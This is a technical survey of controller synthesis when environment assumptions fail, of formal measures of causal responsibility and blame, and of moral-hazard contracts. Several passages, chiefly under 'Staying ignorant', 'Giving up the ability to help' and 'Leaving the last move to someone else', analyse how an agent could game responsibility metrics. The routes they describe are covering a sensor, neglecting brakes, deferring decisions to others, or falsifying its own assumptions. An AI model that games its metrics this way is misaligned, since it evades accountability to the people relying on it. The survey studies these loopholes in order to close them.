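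Any two dominant strategies succeed against exactly the same environments, so it doesn't matter which one a tool returns. The choice between best-effort strategies that are not dominant can matter, because one may succeed in an environment where another fails. A dominant strategy also stays dominant however many environments the designer rules out, but other best-effort strategies can stop being best-effort. For example, waiting at the back door is no longer best-effort once the designer learns that the door no longer opens.

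If every environment strategy has some chance of occurring, the agent strategy most likely to succeed is also best-effort, since any strategy that strictly dominated it would be more likely to succeed. But a strategy can succeed with probability one and still lose to an adversarial environment. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) describes planners that assume each possible effect of an action has some unknown, non-zero probability. If a gripper works on 30 per cent of attempts, it fails ten times in a row less than 3 per cent of the time, and a robot that keeps trying succeeds with probability one. An adversarial environment could still make the gripper fail every time. Bloem and colleagues warn against relying on probabilities alone, because the best strategy against a random environment may not win against a hostile one.

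The terminology is inconsistent. Many writers call best-effort strategies *admissible*. Muvvala and Lahijanian (2024), for example, use that term in *Admissibility Over Winning*, where they argue that a robot should attempt its task even without a winning strategy. D'Ippolito and colleagues use "best effort" for the weaker of their two tests for controllers that break assumptions. Their test concerns assumptions about the environment, whereas best effort here concerns the agent's goal.

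### Winning, pending and losing histories

Comparing whole strategies against every environment is impractical, but an equivalent test examines one history at a time. Take a strategy σ and a history h that can arise under it, and consider the permitted environment strategies that are consistent with h. Under σ, the history is

- *winning* if σ reaches the goal against all of them,
- *losing* if σ reaches the goal against none of them, and
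- *pending* otherwise.

The value of a history h is the best of these labels that any strategy can give it. A strategy is best-effort if and only if it achieves the value of every history that can arise under it. This means it never gives up a guarantee or a chance of reaching the goal. For example, the history in which the robot has just arrived at the house is pending, and a strategy that then drives away makes it losing for no reason.

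Dominance also requires that, at a pending history, every move other than the strategy's own makes winning impossible. A dominant strategy therefore exists unless the agent can reach a point, without having passed through a winning history, where two different moves both leave winning possible. The robot without a sensor is at such a point when it chooses a door.

Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, in *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021), turn the test into an algorithm that solves three games on one graph.

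1. The first game finds the positions from which the agent can force the goal if the environment meets its assumption.
2. The second finds the positions from which the environment can still enforce that assumption.
3. The third keeps the environment within those positions, and finds where the assumption and the goal can both come true if the two sides cooperate.

The resulting strategy guarantees the goal where it can. Elsewhere it acts as if the environment will help. The algorithm takes doubly exponential time, like ordinary synthesis from temporal logic, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up". The algorithm also requires an assumption that the environment can enforce, so the agent cannot succeed by making the assumption false.

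### Trying when the worst case is hopeless

Bloem and colleagues illustrate the cost of giving up with the specification G F (o ∧ X i), where o is an output and i is an input. In the delivery robot's terms this is

G F (offer ∧ X open),

so infinitely often the robot must offer the parcel and find the door open in the next cycle. A door that stays shut defeats every strategy. But a robot that never offers fails against every environment, whereas one that offers in every cycle succeeds whenever the door keeps opening. The two have the same worst case, and an ordinary synthesis tool considers nothing else.

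Best effort rules out a robot that never offers, but it allows one that offers only once in a thousand cycles. All of that robot's histories stay pending, since the door might open after each offer. Offering in every cycle does not dominate this strategy, because the permitted environments include a resident who is irritated by constant offers and opens only to a robot that sometimes stops. The designer can exclude such residents by assuming that the door's behaviour does not depend on the robot's. Offering in every cycle then strictly dominates offering once in a thousand.

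The best-effort standard also doesn't limit how much pressure an agent can put on people. Like the ranking of cooperation levels, it favours the fire alarm over the bell. A robot that rings the bell, waits and then sets off the alarm also reaches residents who would sleep through the bell, so its strategy strictly dominates only ringing the bell. Best effort therefore requires the alarm unless the designer forbids it in the goal.

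### Success wherever success was possible

Almagor and Kupferman (2020), in *Good-Enough Synthesis*, judge a system against fixed sequences of inputs. They call an input sequence *hopeful* for a specification ψ if some sequence of outputs would satisfy ψ together with it. A system is good enough if it satisfies ψ on every hopeful sequence. If O is the set of outputs, the requirement is

(∃O. ψ) → ψ,

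meaning that if any outputs would have worked, the system's own outputs work. The left side depends only on the inputs, so in the basic game the system cannot falsify it.

For the goal "at some point the door is open while the robot offers the parcel", offering in every cycle is good enough, but offering once in a thousand cycles is not, because the door might open only between offers. No strategy is good enough for the foresight formula G (offer ↔ X open), because every sequence of openings is hopeful for it, so the robot would have to predict every opening.

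Some tasks that seem to need foresight become possible. In one of Almagor and Kupferman's examples, recast here as weather forecasting, a forecaster must correctly predict rain for the next day infinitely often, and dry weather infinitely often. No strategy guarantees this, because it might never rain. But predicting every day that tomorrow will be the opposite of today is good enough. A sequence is hopeful only if wet and dry days both keep recurring, so the weather keeps changing in both directions, and the forecast is right at every change.

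Finding a good-enough system is no harder than ordinary synthesis from temporal logic. Testing whether one exists can be much faster if the designer supplies the specification as a deterministic parity automaton. This is a machine that assigns numbered priorities to its states and accepts or rejects infinite histories according to which priorities recur. *The 2-Token Theorem* (2025) shows that the test takes polynomial time for any fixed number of priorities.

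#### What fixed inputs leave out

A fixed input sequence cannot respond to the agent. In the earlier example, the resident opens only for the bell, so a robot that silently holds out the parcel receives an input sequence in which the door never opens. That sequence is not hopeful, so the robot meets this standard, even though ringing would have delivered the parcel. Dominance over environment *strategies* reveals the fault because it compares how the same resident would respond to silence and to the bell.

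In each step, a vacuum cleaner cleans one of two rooms, while the environment may drop dirt in either or both. The goal is to clean up all dirt in the step in which it lands, which is impossible if both rooms get dirty at once. Aminof and colleagues present "clean room A if it is dirty, otherwise room B" as a dominant strategy. It is good enough, but it fails their own test for dominance. When neither room is dirty, the strategy goes to B, though going to A would also be safe in that step. One permitted environment dirties both rooms in the next step if the cleaner went to B and neither if it went to A. The strategy is dominant if the designer assumes that at least one room gets dirty in every step, because then only one move ever keeps success possible.

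Holding the inputs fixed helps engineers who build distributed systems one process at a time. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness* (2022) uses an equivalent notion, *remorse-free dominance*, for cases where no process has a winning strategy of its own. A process may then violate its specification only if no other strategy would have satisfied the specification in the same situation.

#### Measuring performance against what was possible

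Almagor and Kupferman extend hopefulness to goals that a system can meet to varying degrees. A self-driving car might have to speed up for two steps on a clear road and slow down for two steps near an obstacle. It cannot do both when the signals for a clear road and an obstacle come close together. The designer requires the car to reach the highest score that each input sequence allows, instead of assuming that such conflicts never occur.

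They also consider a cleaning robot in a building where the environment controls the doors. Its score can combine the share of rooms it cleaned with the share that were open, for example as a difference or a ratio. This separates the robot's part from the building's, so cleaning three of three open rooms counts as better work than cleaning three of six. The separation depends on the robot having no influence over the doors, because otherwise it could improve its ratio by closing rooms instead of cleaning them.

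A good-enough system may fail without anyone knowing whether success was possible. Almagor and Kupferman suggest adding monitors that report when the specification has become certain to hold or impossible to satisfy. A designer can also split the specification into a strong part, which the system must satisfy in every environment, and a weak part, which it must satisfy only on hopeful inputs.

### After an assumption has failed

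Assumptions often fail through no fault of the system. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight-control system whose guarantees assume that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, the guarantees no longer apply, and the system may stop serving planes altogether. Responding a little more slowly or turning one plane away would be far better. The system might cope with many more than 100 planes, provided they don't all declare an emergency at the same time.

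This happened to a real robot, though a small one. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, built a forklift that carries cargo between stations, and deployed its synthesized controllers without changes. An early specification assumed that after the forklift turned, its distance sensor would be clear in the next step:

G (turning → X clear).

In the corner of a room, the forklift turned 90 degrees, faced another wall and stopped, although its controller had looked right on inspection. Assuming that the sensor would *eventually* clear after a turn did not help, because the forklift then turned once and waited in front of the wall for the sensor to clear. The version that worked assumes only that the forklift will get clear if it keeps turning or backing up.

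Faulty sensor readings caused worse problems. One version of the controller ran continuously in cycles of about 50 milliseconds and read its sensors while the forklift was moving. When it wrongly detected a station, the forklift stopped to drop its cargo, but the next reading showed no station. This broke an assumption that the station reading does not change while the forklift stands still, and the forklift went on stopping forever. In another case, flickering distance readings broke the assumption that the forklift meets at most two obstacles between stations, and it drove forward indefinitely without stopping for obstacles. Both behaviours still satisfied the specification, because it only constrains the forklift while the assumptions hold.

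The simplest remedy is to change the payoffs so that the system always has a reason to meet its guarantees. Bloem and colleagues assign 2 for meeting the guarantees, whether or not the assumption holds, and only 1 for missing them when the assumption fails. When the system cannot meet all its guarantees, *robust synthesis* keeps its failures in proportion to the environment's violations. Suppose a system must grant two kinds of request but never both at once, and assumes that the two never arrive together. If they do, it should skip one and carry on, but the plain implication would let it ignore all requests from then on. A designer can compare the number of steps in which the environment broke its assumptions with the number in which the system broke its guarantees. This comparison works for safety properties but not for liveness properties.

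The goal of Ehlers and Topcu's method is *k-resilience*. The system must keep its guarantees through up to k violations of its safety assumptions, provided that a long enough period without violations follows for it to recover. With k = 2, a forklift would have to withstand two false readings before a run of good ones. If tolerating one kind of violation makes it impossible to tolerate another, the method shows the designer the best combinations the system can tolerate.

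Robust synthesis still optimizes for the worst case, so the resulting controller may do less than it could in a friendly environment. Li and colleagues propose calling for human help only when the environment looks hostile. Their tool computes how an adversary would defeat the controller, then checks whether the real environment is behaving that way. If it is, the controller alerts an operator some steps before failure becomes possible. This suits an aircraft or a car with somebody at the controls.

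### Repairing the specification

A designer can also treat a violation as evidence that the specification was wrong. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, start from a realizable specification with assumptions A and guarantees G, and a recorded history that violates A. An adaptation is a new pair (A′, G′) such that

- the recorded history satisfies A′,
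- A′ is strictly weaker than A,
- G′ is no stronger than G, and
- the new specification is realizable.

An adaptation with no assumptions and no guarantees meets all four conditions, so the difficulty is choosing a good one. Between adaptations with the same assumptions, Georgescu and colleagues prefer the one with stronger guarantees.

Georgescu and colleagues use the running example of an arbiter that shares a data bus between two devices. It must eventually grant every request, never grant both devices access at once, and grant nothing while the bus is locked. The original specification assumes that the bus is never locked, and this assumption fails when somebody locks it. An earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked bus, so the repaired arbiter grants access even when the bus is locked. Georgescu and colleagues instead weaken "always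 unlocked" to "unlocked infinitely often", which preserves every guarantee. Their learning-based method also found adaptations that kept all the original guarantees in the five case studies, and it outperformed a baseline that deletes broken assumptions and unrealizable guarantees.

Another candidate repair in the same paper shows why realizability alone is a risky test. It replaces the assumption with "whenever a device has access, the bus is unlocked". The paper classifies this as a realizable repair that gives up no guarantees. But the arbiter is not allowed to grant access while the bus is locked, and the environment can satisfy the new assumption by keeping the bus locked for as long as the arbiter grants nothing, so requests would wait forever. The arbiter can avoid this only by granting access while the bus is locked, which breaks the assumption and is another case of assumption falsification.

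Another option is to keep the task and give the robot new abilities. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose new skills when an assumption in the robot's specification is violated. In one example, a robot must not bring an empty cup to a certain area, and its specification assumes that a cup's contents change only while the cup is on a table. The cup becomes empty while the robot is carrying it there, so the robot needs a new skill for turning back. A formal tool relaxes the broken assumption, adds the proposed skill and checks whether the specification is realizable. If it is not, the tool returns a plain-language explanation of the failure and the model tries again, up to five times.

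They tested 12 violations with three runs each, using OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024.

| Method | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| full method | 97% |
| without feedback from the formal tool | 72% |
| without plain-language descriptions of the robot and its strategy | 56% |

In the smallest workspace, a purely formal repair method took 144 seconds on average, compared with 92 seconds for the full method. In the three larger workspaces, it never finished within the 3,000-second limit. The check shows that the new skills would be sufficient if they worked as described, but not that the robot can physically perform them.

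Both repair methods start from an observed violation, so they work only for safety assumptions. Neither would repair the assumption that a resident will eventually come to the door, for example, because however long the wait has been, the resident could still come.

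## Formal definitions of responsibility for an outcome

Winning, dominant and best-effort strategies are standards for choosing what to do before anyone knows how the environment will behave. Theories of responsibility can also be applied after the outcome is known. For example, when the parcel has not arrived, the resident wants to know how much the robot contributed to that.

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, by Giuseppe De Giacomo, Emiliano Lorini, Timothy Parker and Gianmarco Parretti, connects the two subjects. It covers *causal* responsibility, which concerns only whether an agent's choice brought about an outcome. Moral and legal responsibility also require other conditions.

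### Making an outcome happen and letting it happen

Let ω be an outcome, σ the agent's strategy and e the environment's.

- The agent is *actively* responsible for ω if σ produces ω against every permitted environment strategy, and some other pair of strategies would have avoided it.
- The agent is *passively* responsible for ω if σ and e produce ω, and a different agent strategy would have avoided it against the same e.

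The second half of the active test keeps agents from being responsible for inevitable outcomes, such as the sunrise. The test comes from STIT logic, a family of logics built around the phrase "sees to it that", where it is called deliberative seeing-to-it.

De Giacomo and colleagues use the example of a robot that looks after a plant for a day. The robot can water the plant in the morning, the afternoon, both or neither, and rain may also fall in either period. If all that matters is whether the plant gets any water, there are four cases.

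| Robot | Weather | Plant | Actively responsible? | Passively responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waters | dry | gets water | yes | yes |
| waters | rain | gets water | yes | no: the rain would have been enough |
| never waters | rain | gets water | no | no |
| never waters | dry | gets none | no: it might have rained | yes |

Active and passive responsibility do not imply each other. For example, a robot that lets the plant dry out is only passively responsible, while one that waters it in the rain is only actively responsible.

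The passive test is based on the idea that people are responsible for something only if they could have done otherwise. Harry Frankfurt named this the principle of alternate possibilities in a 1969 paper that argued against it. His cases resemble the second row of the table. A person acts for their own reasons, but a hidden backup would have ensured the same result anyway. Many people still hold that person responsible.

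### Responsibility without an excuse

The passive test can make an agent responsible for guessing wrong. Suppose the plant must get water exactly once, and a shower and a watering count separately. A robot that waters in the morning fails if it then rains. Under the passive test it is responsible, because doing nothing would have met the goal, even though it had no forecast.

De Giacomo and colleagues therefore define *inexcusable* passive responsibility. It requires that the alternative strategy would have avoided the bad outcome this time and also dominates the agent's own strategy, so the agent had no reason to prefer its own. The results for every combination are as follows.

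| Robot waters | No rain | Morning rain | Afternoon rain | Rain both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | responsible, with an excuse | success | success | not responsible |
| morning only | success | responsible, with an excuse | responsible, with an excuse | not responsible |
| afternoon only | success | no excuse | responsible, with an excuse | not responsible |
| both times | no excuse | no excuse | no excuse | not responsible |

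If it rains twice, the robot cannot keep the count at one. Watering twice always fails, so every other strategy dominates it. A robot that waters every afternoon has no excuse for failing after a wet morning, because it could have watered only after a dry morning, which never does worse.

On each of the four kinds of day, a robot that waits to see whether the morning is dry does at least as well as one that waters in the morning. Morning watering counts as excusable only because the model also permits weather that depends on what the robot does, such as rain that falls twice whenever the robot waits. If the designer ruled out such weather, the robot would have no excuse for watering on a morning when it rained.

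### Before and after the event

*Attribution* assigns responsibility after the event. The strict definition requires knowing the environment's whole strategy, including what it would have done if the agent had acted differently, which nobody can observe. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore also define attribution from the history alone, under which the agent is responsible if it would be responsible against *some* permitted environment strategy that fits the history. This makes it easier to find the agent responsible. In the table, the robot is not responsible after two showers. But the same history also fits weather that would have rained less if the robot had acted differently, so on the history alone the robot is passively responsible.

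Before the event, an agent *anticipates* responsibility if some permitted environment would make it responsible. The central theorem links anticipation to the standards used in synthesis.

| Responsibility for ω | The agent anticipates it exactly when its strategy is |
|---|---|
| passive | not dominant for avoiding ω |
| inexcusable passive | not best-effort for avoiding ω |
| active | winning for ω, provided ω was avoidable |

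Best-effort strategies always exist, so an agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility. A best-effort strategy also avoids passive responsibility whenever any strategy can. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that inexcusable responsibility is the most useful of the three notions.

Finding a strategy that avoids responsibility is 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case it takes doubly exponential time, like ordinary synthesis. Checking a finished strategy takes time polynomial in the size of the strategy but doubly exponential in the size of the environment's description.

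### Degrees of responsibility

The passive test gives an odd result for a committee. If eleven members vote unanimously for a candidate, no single voter could have changed the outcome, so under this test none of them is responsible for it.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), replace the yes-or-no test with a number. They allow changes to other facts first. If k is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome would depend on the agent's action, the agent's degree of responsibility is

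1 / (k + 1),

and it is 0 if the action was not a cause at all. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch before the count is 6–5 and the remaining voter becomes decisive. So k = 5, and each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side is already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. After a vote of 1001–0 it is 1/501.

Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively. One weakness is that it ignores the size of the changes it counts. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter casts a block of eight votes and another casts a smaller block for the same winner. The large voter's degree of responsibility is 1. The small voter's is 1/2, because one change, splitting the large block four against four, makes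 the small block decisive. The small voter's degree would still be 1/2 if the blocks were 1,000 votes and one vote.

The degree of responsibility also falls as the group grows, so conspirators can each lower their own degree by recruiting more people than they need. The same property is useful in engineering, where Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to assess fault tolerance, since a system can survive the failure of a part with a low degree.

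Their second measure, *blame*, accounts for what the agent knew. It is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations s that the agent considered possible before acting:

blame = Σ Pr(s) × (degree of responsibility in s).

Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and each knows only that one of the ten rifles, chosen at random, holds a live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

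### Dividing responsibility among players

Chockler and Halpern's degrees are not shares of a whole. After a 6–5 vote, six people each have degree 1. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, divide the responsibility instead. They describe a situation as a tree of moves by players and by chance, in which a player may be unable to tell some positions apart. They first ask which *groups* are responsible for an outcome:

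- A group is *forward* responsible if, from the start, it has a strategy that avoids the outcome whatever the others do.
- It is *strategically* responsible if, at some point in the actual play, it could have guaranteed avoiding the outcome, given what it knew then.
- It is *causally* responsible if it could have avoided the outcome by acting differently while the others kept their strategies and chance its results, whether or not it knew this.

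In each case the group must also be minimal, so that it would no longer qualify if anyone left.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides responsibility among individual players. Players join a group one at a time in some order, and the player whose arrival makes the group responsible gets all the responsibility for the outcome in that order. Each player's share is the average of what they get over all possible orders.

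In one example, three people need first aid after a car accident. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can help one victim. The outcome in question is that at least one victim dies.

| What happens | Notion | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody has acted yet | forward | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| first and third help | strategic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| only the first helps, and the others would refuse regardless | causal | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
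| only the first helps, but the fourth would have followed the third's example | causal | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

In the last row, the third bystander could have saved everyone alone, because helping would have led the fourth to help too. The second could have done so only if the fourth had also acted differently. The third bystander completes a responsible group in four of the six possible orderings of these three.

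The same method gives different numbers from Chockler and Halpern's for an eleven-person vote.

| Vote | Degree of each winning voter | Causal share of each winning voter |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |

Baier and colleagues give a share of 1/4 for the 7–4 vote, which appears to be a mistake because their definition requires the seven shares to add up to one. The degree measures how close a voter came to being decisive, so it is better suited to comparing one vote with another, while the share is better suited to splitting a cost.

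The two accounts also disagree about who caused what. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Chockler and Halpern count only Suzy's throw as a cause, because Billy's rock never hit anything. Baier and colleagues hold both responsible, since neither could have saved the bottle alone but they could have together. They then replace the children with two assassins who fire at the same person without knowing of each other. A court would be unlikely to acquit the one whose bullet arrived second. But Chockler and Halpern's answer is also appealing if the question is who should pay for the bottle.

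Baier and colleagues can check in polynomial time whether a given group is responsible. This is consistent with the doubly exponential complexity above because their input is the whole game tree, which can be vastly larger than a formula that describes the same game.

#### Leaving a share to chance

The forward and strategic notions require a guarantee, so they are hard to apply when an attempt may fail by bad luck. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses probabilities instead. Suppose two self-driving cars approach an icy junction. If the first car brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and if the second brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.6. The cars crash if neither stops, and in this example neither brakes.

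For each group of cars, Mu and Najib hold that group's actual choices fixed and have all the other cars act to make a crash as unlikely as possible.

| Choices held fixed | Lowest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither car's | 0.12 |
| first car's | 0.6 |
| second car's | 0.2 |
| both cars' | 1 |

The Shapley value then averages how much each car's choice adds:

first car: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
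second car: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car has the larger share because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked, and neither car is responsible for it. The formula thus separates the agents' part from the environment's, but it requires a reliable model of the ice.

### When nobody is responsible

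Sometimes a group produces a bad outcome that it could have avoided, yet no individual meets the test for responsibility. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees call this a *responsibility void*, and others call it a responsibility gap. Baier and colleagues' responsibility shares leave a void only if the outcome was impossible or all the players together could not have ruled it out. Voids are more common in accounts that test individuals directly.

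*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) uses two tests of responsibility for games in which players move in turn. An agent is *counterfactually* responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the play, it had a strategy guaranteed to prevent it. An agent is responsible for *seeing to* an outcome if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, never lost that ability, and made the move after which the outcome was inevitable.

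Shi uses the example of Barry Beach, who petitioned for clemency while imprisoned in Montana for murder. A state board could deny the petition or recommend it to the governor, who could then grant or refuse it. If the board denies it, the board has seen to it that Beach stays in prison. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses, the governor is responsible under both tests. Shi proves that with two agents, someone is responsible for every avoidable outcome.

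In 2014 a third agent joined the game. The legislature considered a bill that would let the governor decide without the board. Suppose the legislature rejects the bill and the board then denies the petition. On Shi's tests, nobody is responsible for Beach remaining in prison:

- The legislature could not guarantee his release, because the governor might have refused.
- The board could not guarantee it either, for the same reason. Nor did it see to his imprisonment, because at the start the legislature could still have bypassed it.
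- The governor never got to decide.

The gap depends on reading "could have prevented it" strictly, as being able to guarantee prevention whatever the others do. De Giacomo and colleagues' passive test instead holds the others' strategies fixed. Under that test, the board is responsible if the governor would have granted clemency, and the governor had expressed support for it. The drawback is that someone has to establish what the governor would have done.

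*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example in which no one is responsible under the demanding reading. Two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and either can break the legal limit alone. If only one releases its pollutant, neither is counterfactually responsible, because the factory that did so could not have guaranteed that the other would hold back. But if the second factory releases its pollutant after seeing the first hold back, it is responsible, because it could have guaranteed that the limit was kept.

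Shi's remedy is *higher-order* responsibility, which is responsibility for nobody being responsible. The legislature could have left the final decision, and responsibility for it, to the governor by approving the bill. The board could have done the same by recommending clemency, so both are responsible for the gap. Shi proves that for any avoidable outcome in a finite game, someone is responsible at a high enough order. In the actual case, the Montana House approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

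Keeping responsibility clear can require a group to give up making decisions together. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, study how accountability blurs when several agents share responsibility. They prove that two agents can avoid this only if one of them decides alone, and that larger groups can avoid it only by electing one member to decide.

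### Responsibility as an objective

If a robot cannot guarantee a delivery, its designer might tell it to minimise its responsibility for failed deliveries. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) studies this proposal for agents with several goals, such as a robot that cleans a shopping centre while customers get in its way. In related work, Mu and Najib compute stable strategies for agents that trade off responsibility against reward.

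Parker and colleagues define an excuse as a possible situation in which the agent's strategy would have done better than the one its accuser recommends. They considered also requiring that the strategy would have done better by at least as much as it fell short. But this requirement can produce cycles. Suppose the robot has three strategies, the customer may behave in three ways, and the robot completes the following numbers of jobs.

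| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Strategy C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

With the first customer, B falls three jobs short of A, and it never beats A by more than two. B therefore has no strong excuse, so the robot should prefer A to B. By the same reasoning, it should prefer B to C and C to A.

With the weaker excuse, minimising responsibility matches two familiar standards. Minimising *inexcusable* responsibility means choosing a best-effort strategy, and minimising *passive* responsibility means minimising regret, the worst shortfall from what the agent could have achieved given what the others did. At least one strategy always does both, and Parker and colleagues recommend choosing such a strategy.

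This is reassuring because it means an agent cannot minimise its responsibility by trying less hard. But the agent also has the same faults as best effort. For example, a delivery robot with no other goal must still set off the fire alarm when nobody answers the bell.

If a quiet night is added as a second, less important goal, the robot can justify ringing the bell and leaving, since the alarm would have been pointless if nobody was home. Minimising regret still means sounding the alarm, because a missed delivery is a worse shortfall than a disturbed night. If the two goals matter equally, ringing the bell and leaving dominates ringing it and then sounding the alarm. The definitions don't set the goals' relative importance, so the designer has to choose it.

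#### Staying ignorant

An agent told only to minimise blame might have a reason to avoid learning what harm its actions could cause. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. In Chockler and Halpern's account, the doctor may have degree of responsibility 1 but has degree of blame 0, because the doctor considered no situation in which the drug would kill the patient.

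Chockler and Halpern reply that a court can calculate blame from what the doctor *should* have known. The blame is then high, because the side effect is well documented and a blood-pressure test was available. This seems right, but someone must still decide what the agent should have known, because the formula takes that as an input.

Passive and causal responsibility do not allow this evasion, because they ignore what the agent knew. Strategic responsibility can allow it, depending on where the model begins. In the earlier delivery robot example, a light sensor shows the robot which door the resident will use. Assume the resident is always home, and the robot covers its sensor and then waits at the wrong door. If the model begins after the sensor is covered, the robot is not strategically responsible, because it could not guarantee delivery from that point. If the model includes covering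 the sensor as a move, the robot is responsible, because it could still have guaranteed delivery just before that move. Including the move also removes the robot's excuse under the inexcusable notion.

#### Giving up the ability to help

Any test based on whether the agent could have prevented the outcome rewards an agent for being unable to prevent it. In Mu and Najib's junction example, suppose neither car brakes and the first car's brakes get worse. Their formula then gives the following shares of responsibility.

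| First car's chance of failing to stop | First car's share | Second car's share | Share of neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A car with no working brakes bears no responsibility for failing to brake, and part of the responsibility it would bear if its brakes worked shifts to the other car. A fleet owner could therefore lower its cars' responsibility scores by neglecting brake maintenance.

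If the first car chose to neglect its brakes, the remedy is again to start the model earlier, so that its strategy includes that choice. A different strategy could have kept the brakes in order, so the lowest possible crash probabilities are then those of the original table, and the car's share returns to 0.64. Active responsibility applies only to the extreme case, in which giving up the ability guarantees the bad outcome. A robot that destroys its parcel is therefore actively responsible for the missed delivery. A car with bad brakes might still get through the junction safely, so neglecting them does not make it actively responsible for a crash.

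#### Leaving the last move to someone else

The bystander example shows a third way for an agent to avoid strategic responsibility, which is to refuse early, while others can still step in. When the second bystander walks past, two others can still help, but nobody is left when the fourth does, so strategic responsibility falls entirely on the fourth.

Causal responsibility partly prevents this. If the first and third bystanders help and the second and fourth would refuse whatever happened, the two who refuse each bear half the responsibility, because either could have saved the last victim. But these shares depend on what each person would have done in situations that never arose, and an agent can misreport that if its strategy is hidden.

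In the clemency case, a board that recommends release and expects a refusal passes all first-order responsibility to the governor. Under Shi's higher-order notion, the board is counterfactually responsible for the governor's responsibility. Using this notion as an objective would be perverse, however, because the only way the board can guarantee that the governor will not be responsible for Beach's imprisonment is to deny the petition, which keeps Beach in prison.

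## Rewards that depend on luck and on other people's actions

To minimise its responsibility, an agent needs a model of what everyone else would have done. Employers rarely have such a model. They usually see a result, such as a month's sales, that depends on both the employee's effort and luck, and they have to decide how much to pay for it. Economists call the employer the *principal* and the employee the *agent*. The principal cannot see effort and can reward only things that effort affects, a problem known as *moral hazard*.

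Most people dislike risk in their income, so the more a contract makes an agent's pay depend on luck, the more the principal has to pay them. Filtering out the luck saves the principal that extra money. An agent who didn't mind risk could simply pay the principal a fixed fee for the job and keep the whole result, which would give them a strong reason to work.

### Which signals belong in a contract

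Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a second signal can improve a contract that already depends on the result. Let x be the result, y the other signal and a the agent's effort, and let f(x, y; a) be the probability density of x and y together. The signal y is *uninformative* if, for every level of effort,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a).

Effort then appears only in h, which does not contain y, so anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y. Otherwise y is informative. Holmström proved that a signal can make both sides better off if and only if it is informative, a result now called the *informativeness principle*. Even a very noisy informative signal can do this if it costs nothing to collect, because the contract can give it a small weight.

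In burglary insurance, for example, the size of a loss can be an uninformative signal. Suppose good locks make a break-in less likely but do not affect how much a burglar takes. Once a break-in has happened, the insurer learns nothing more about the locks from the size of the loss. An insurer that can bear the risk should therefore charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest, however large the loss.

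Holmström's example of an informative signal is a machine with two parts that can fail. A repairer's care lengthens the life of one part and has no effect on the other. If the contract can depend on which part failed, the repairer should earn more when it was the other part. For example, if the repairer's part lasts 100 days on average, then in Holmström's model the repairer earns the same when that part fails after 300 days as when the other part fails after 200. Pay still rises with running time when the other part fails, because the longer the repairer's part has survived, the stronger the evidence of care.

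Holmström (2016) acknowledged in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, that this reasoning is somewhat odd. In the model, the principal can work out in advance how hard the agent will work under a given contract, so there is nothing to infer. Yet the best contract takes the same form as if the principal were a statistician weighing evidence of effort.

Basing pay strictly on what the result implies about effort can produce strange contracts. Suppose that luck adds either about 0 or about 10 to the result and that effort adds 1. A result near 10 then suggests good luck and no effort, while a result near 1 suggests bad luck and effort, so the contract pays more for 1 than for 10. An agent who got 10 would destroy most of it, if possible, to be paid more. Economists usually exclude such contracts by requiring that pay never fall as the result rises.

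The original proof also uses a shortcut to find the agent's best level of effort, and this shortcut is not always valid. In *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb show that an informative signal can be worthless when the shortcut fails, but only if several quantities in the problem coincide exactly.

### Subtracting a peer's result

Suppose two couriers work neighbouring streets, and a public holiday empties both. Write e for effort, s for the shock they share and n for each courier's private luck. Their results are

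x₁ = e₁ + s + n₁
x₂ = e₂ + s + n₂.

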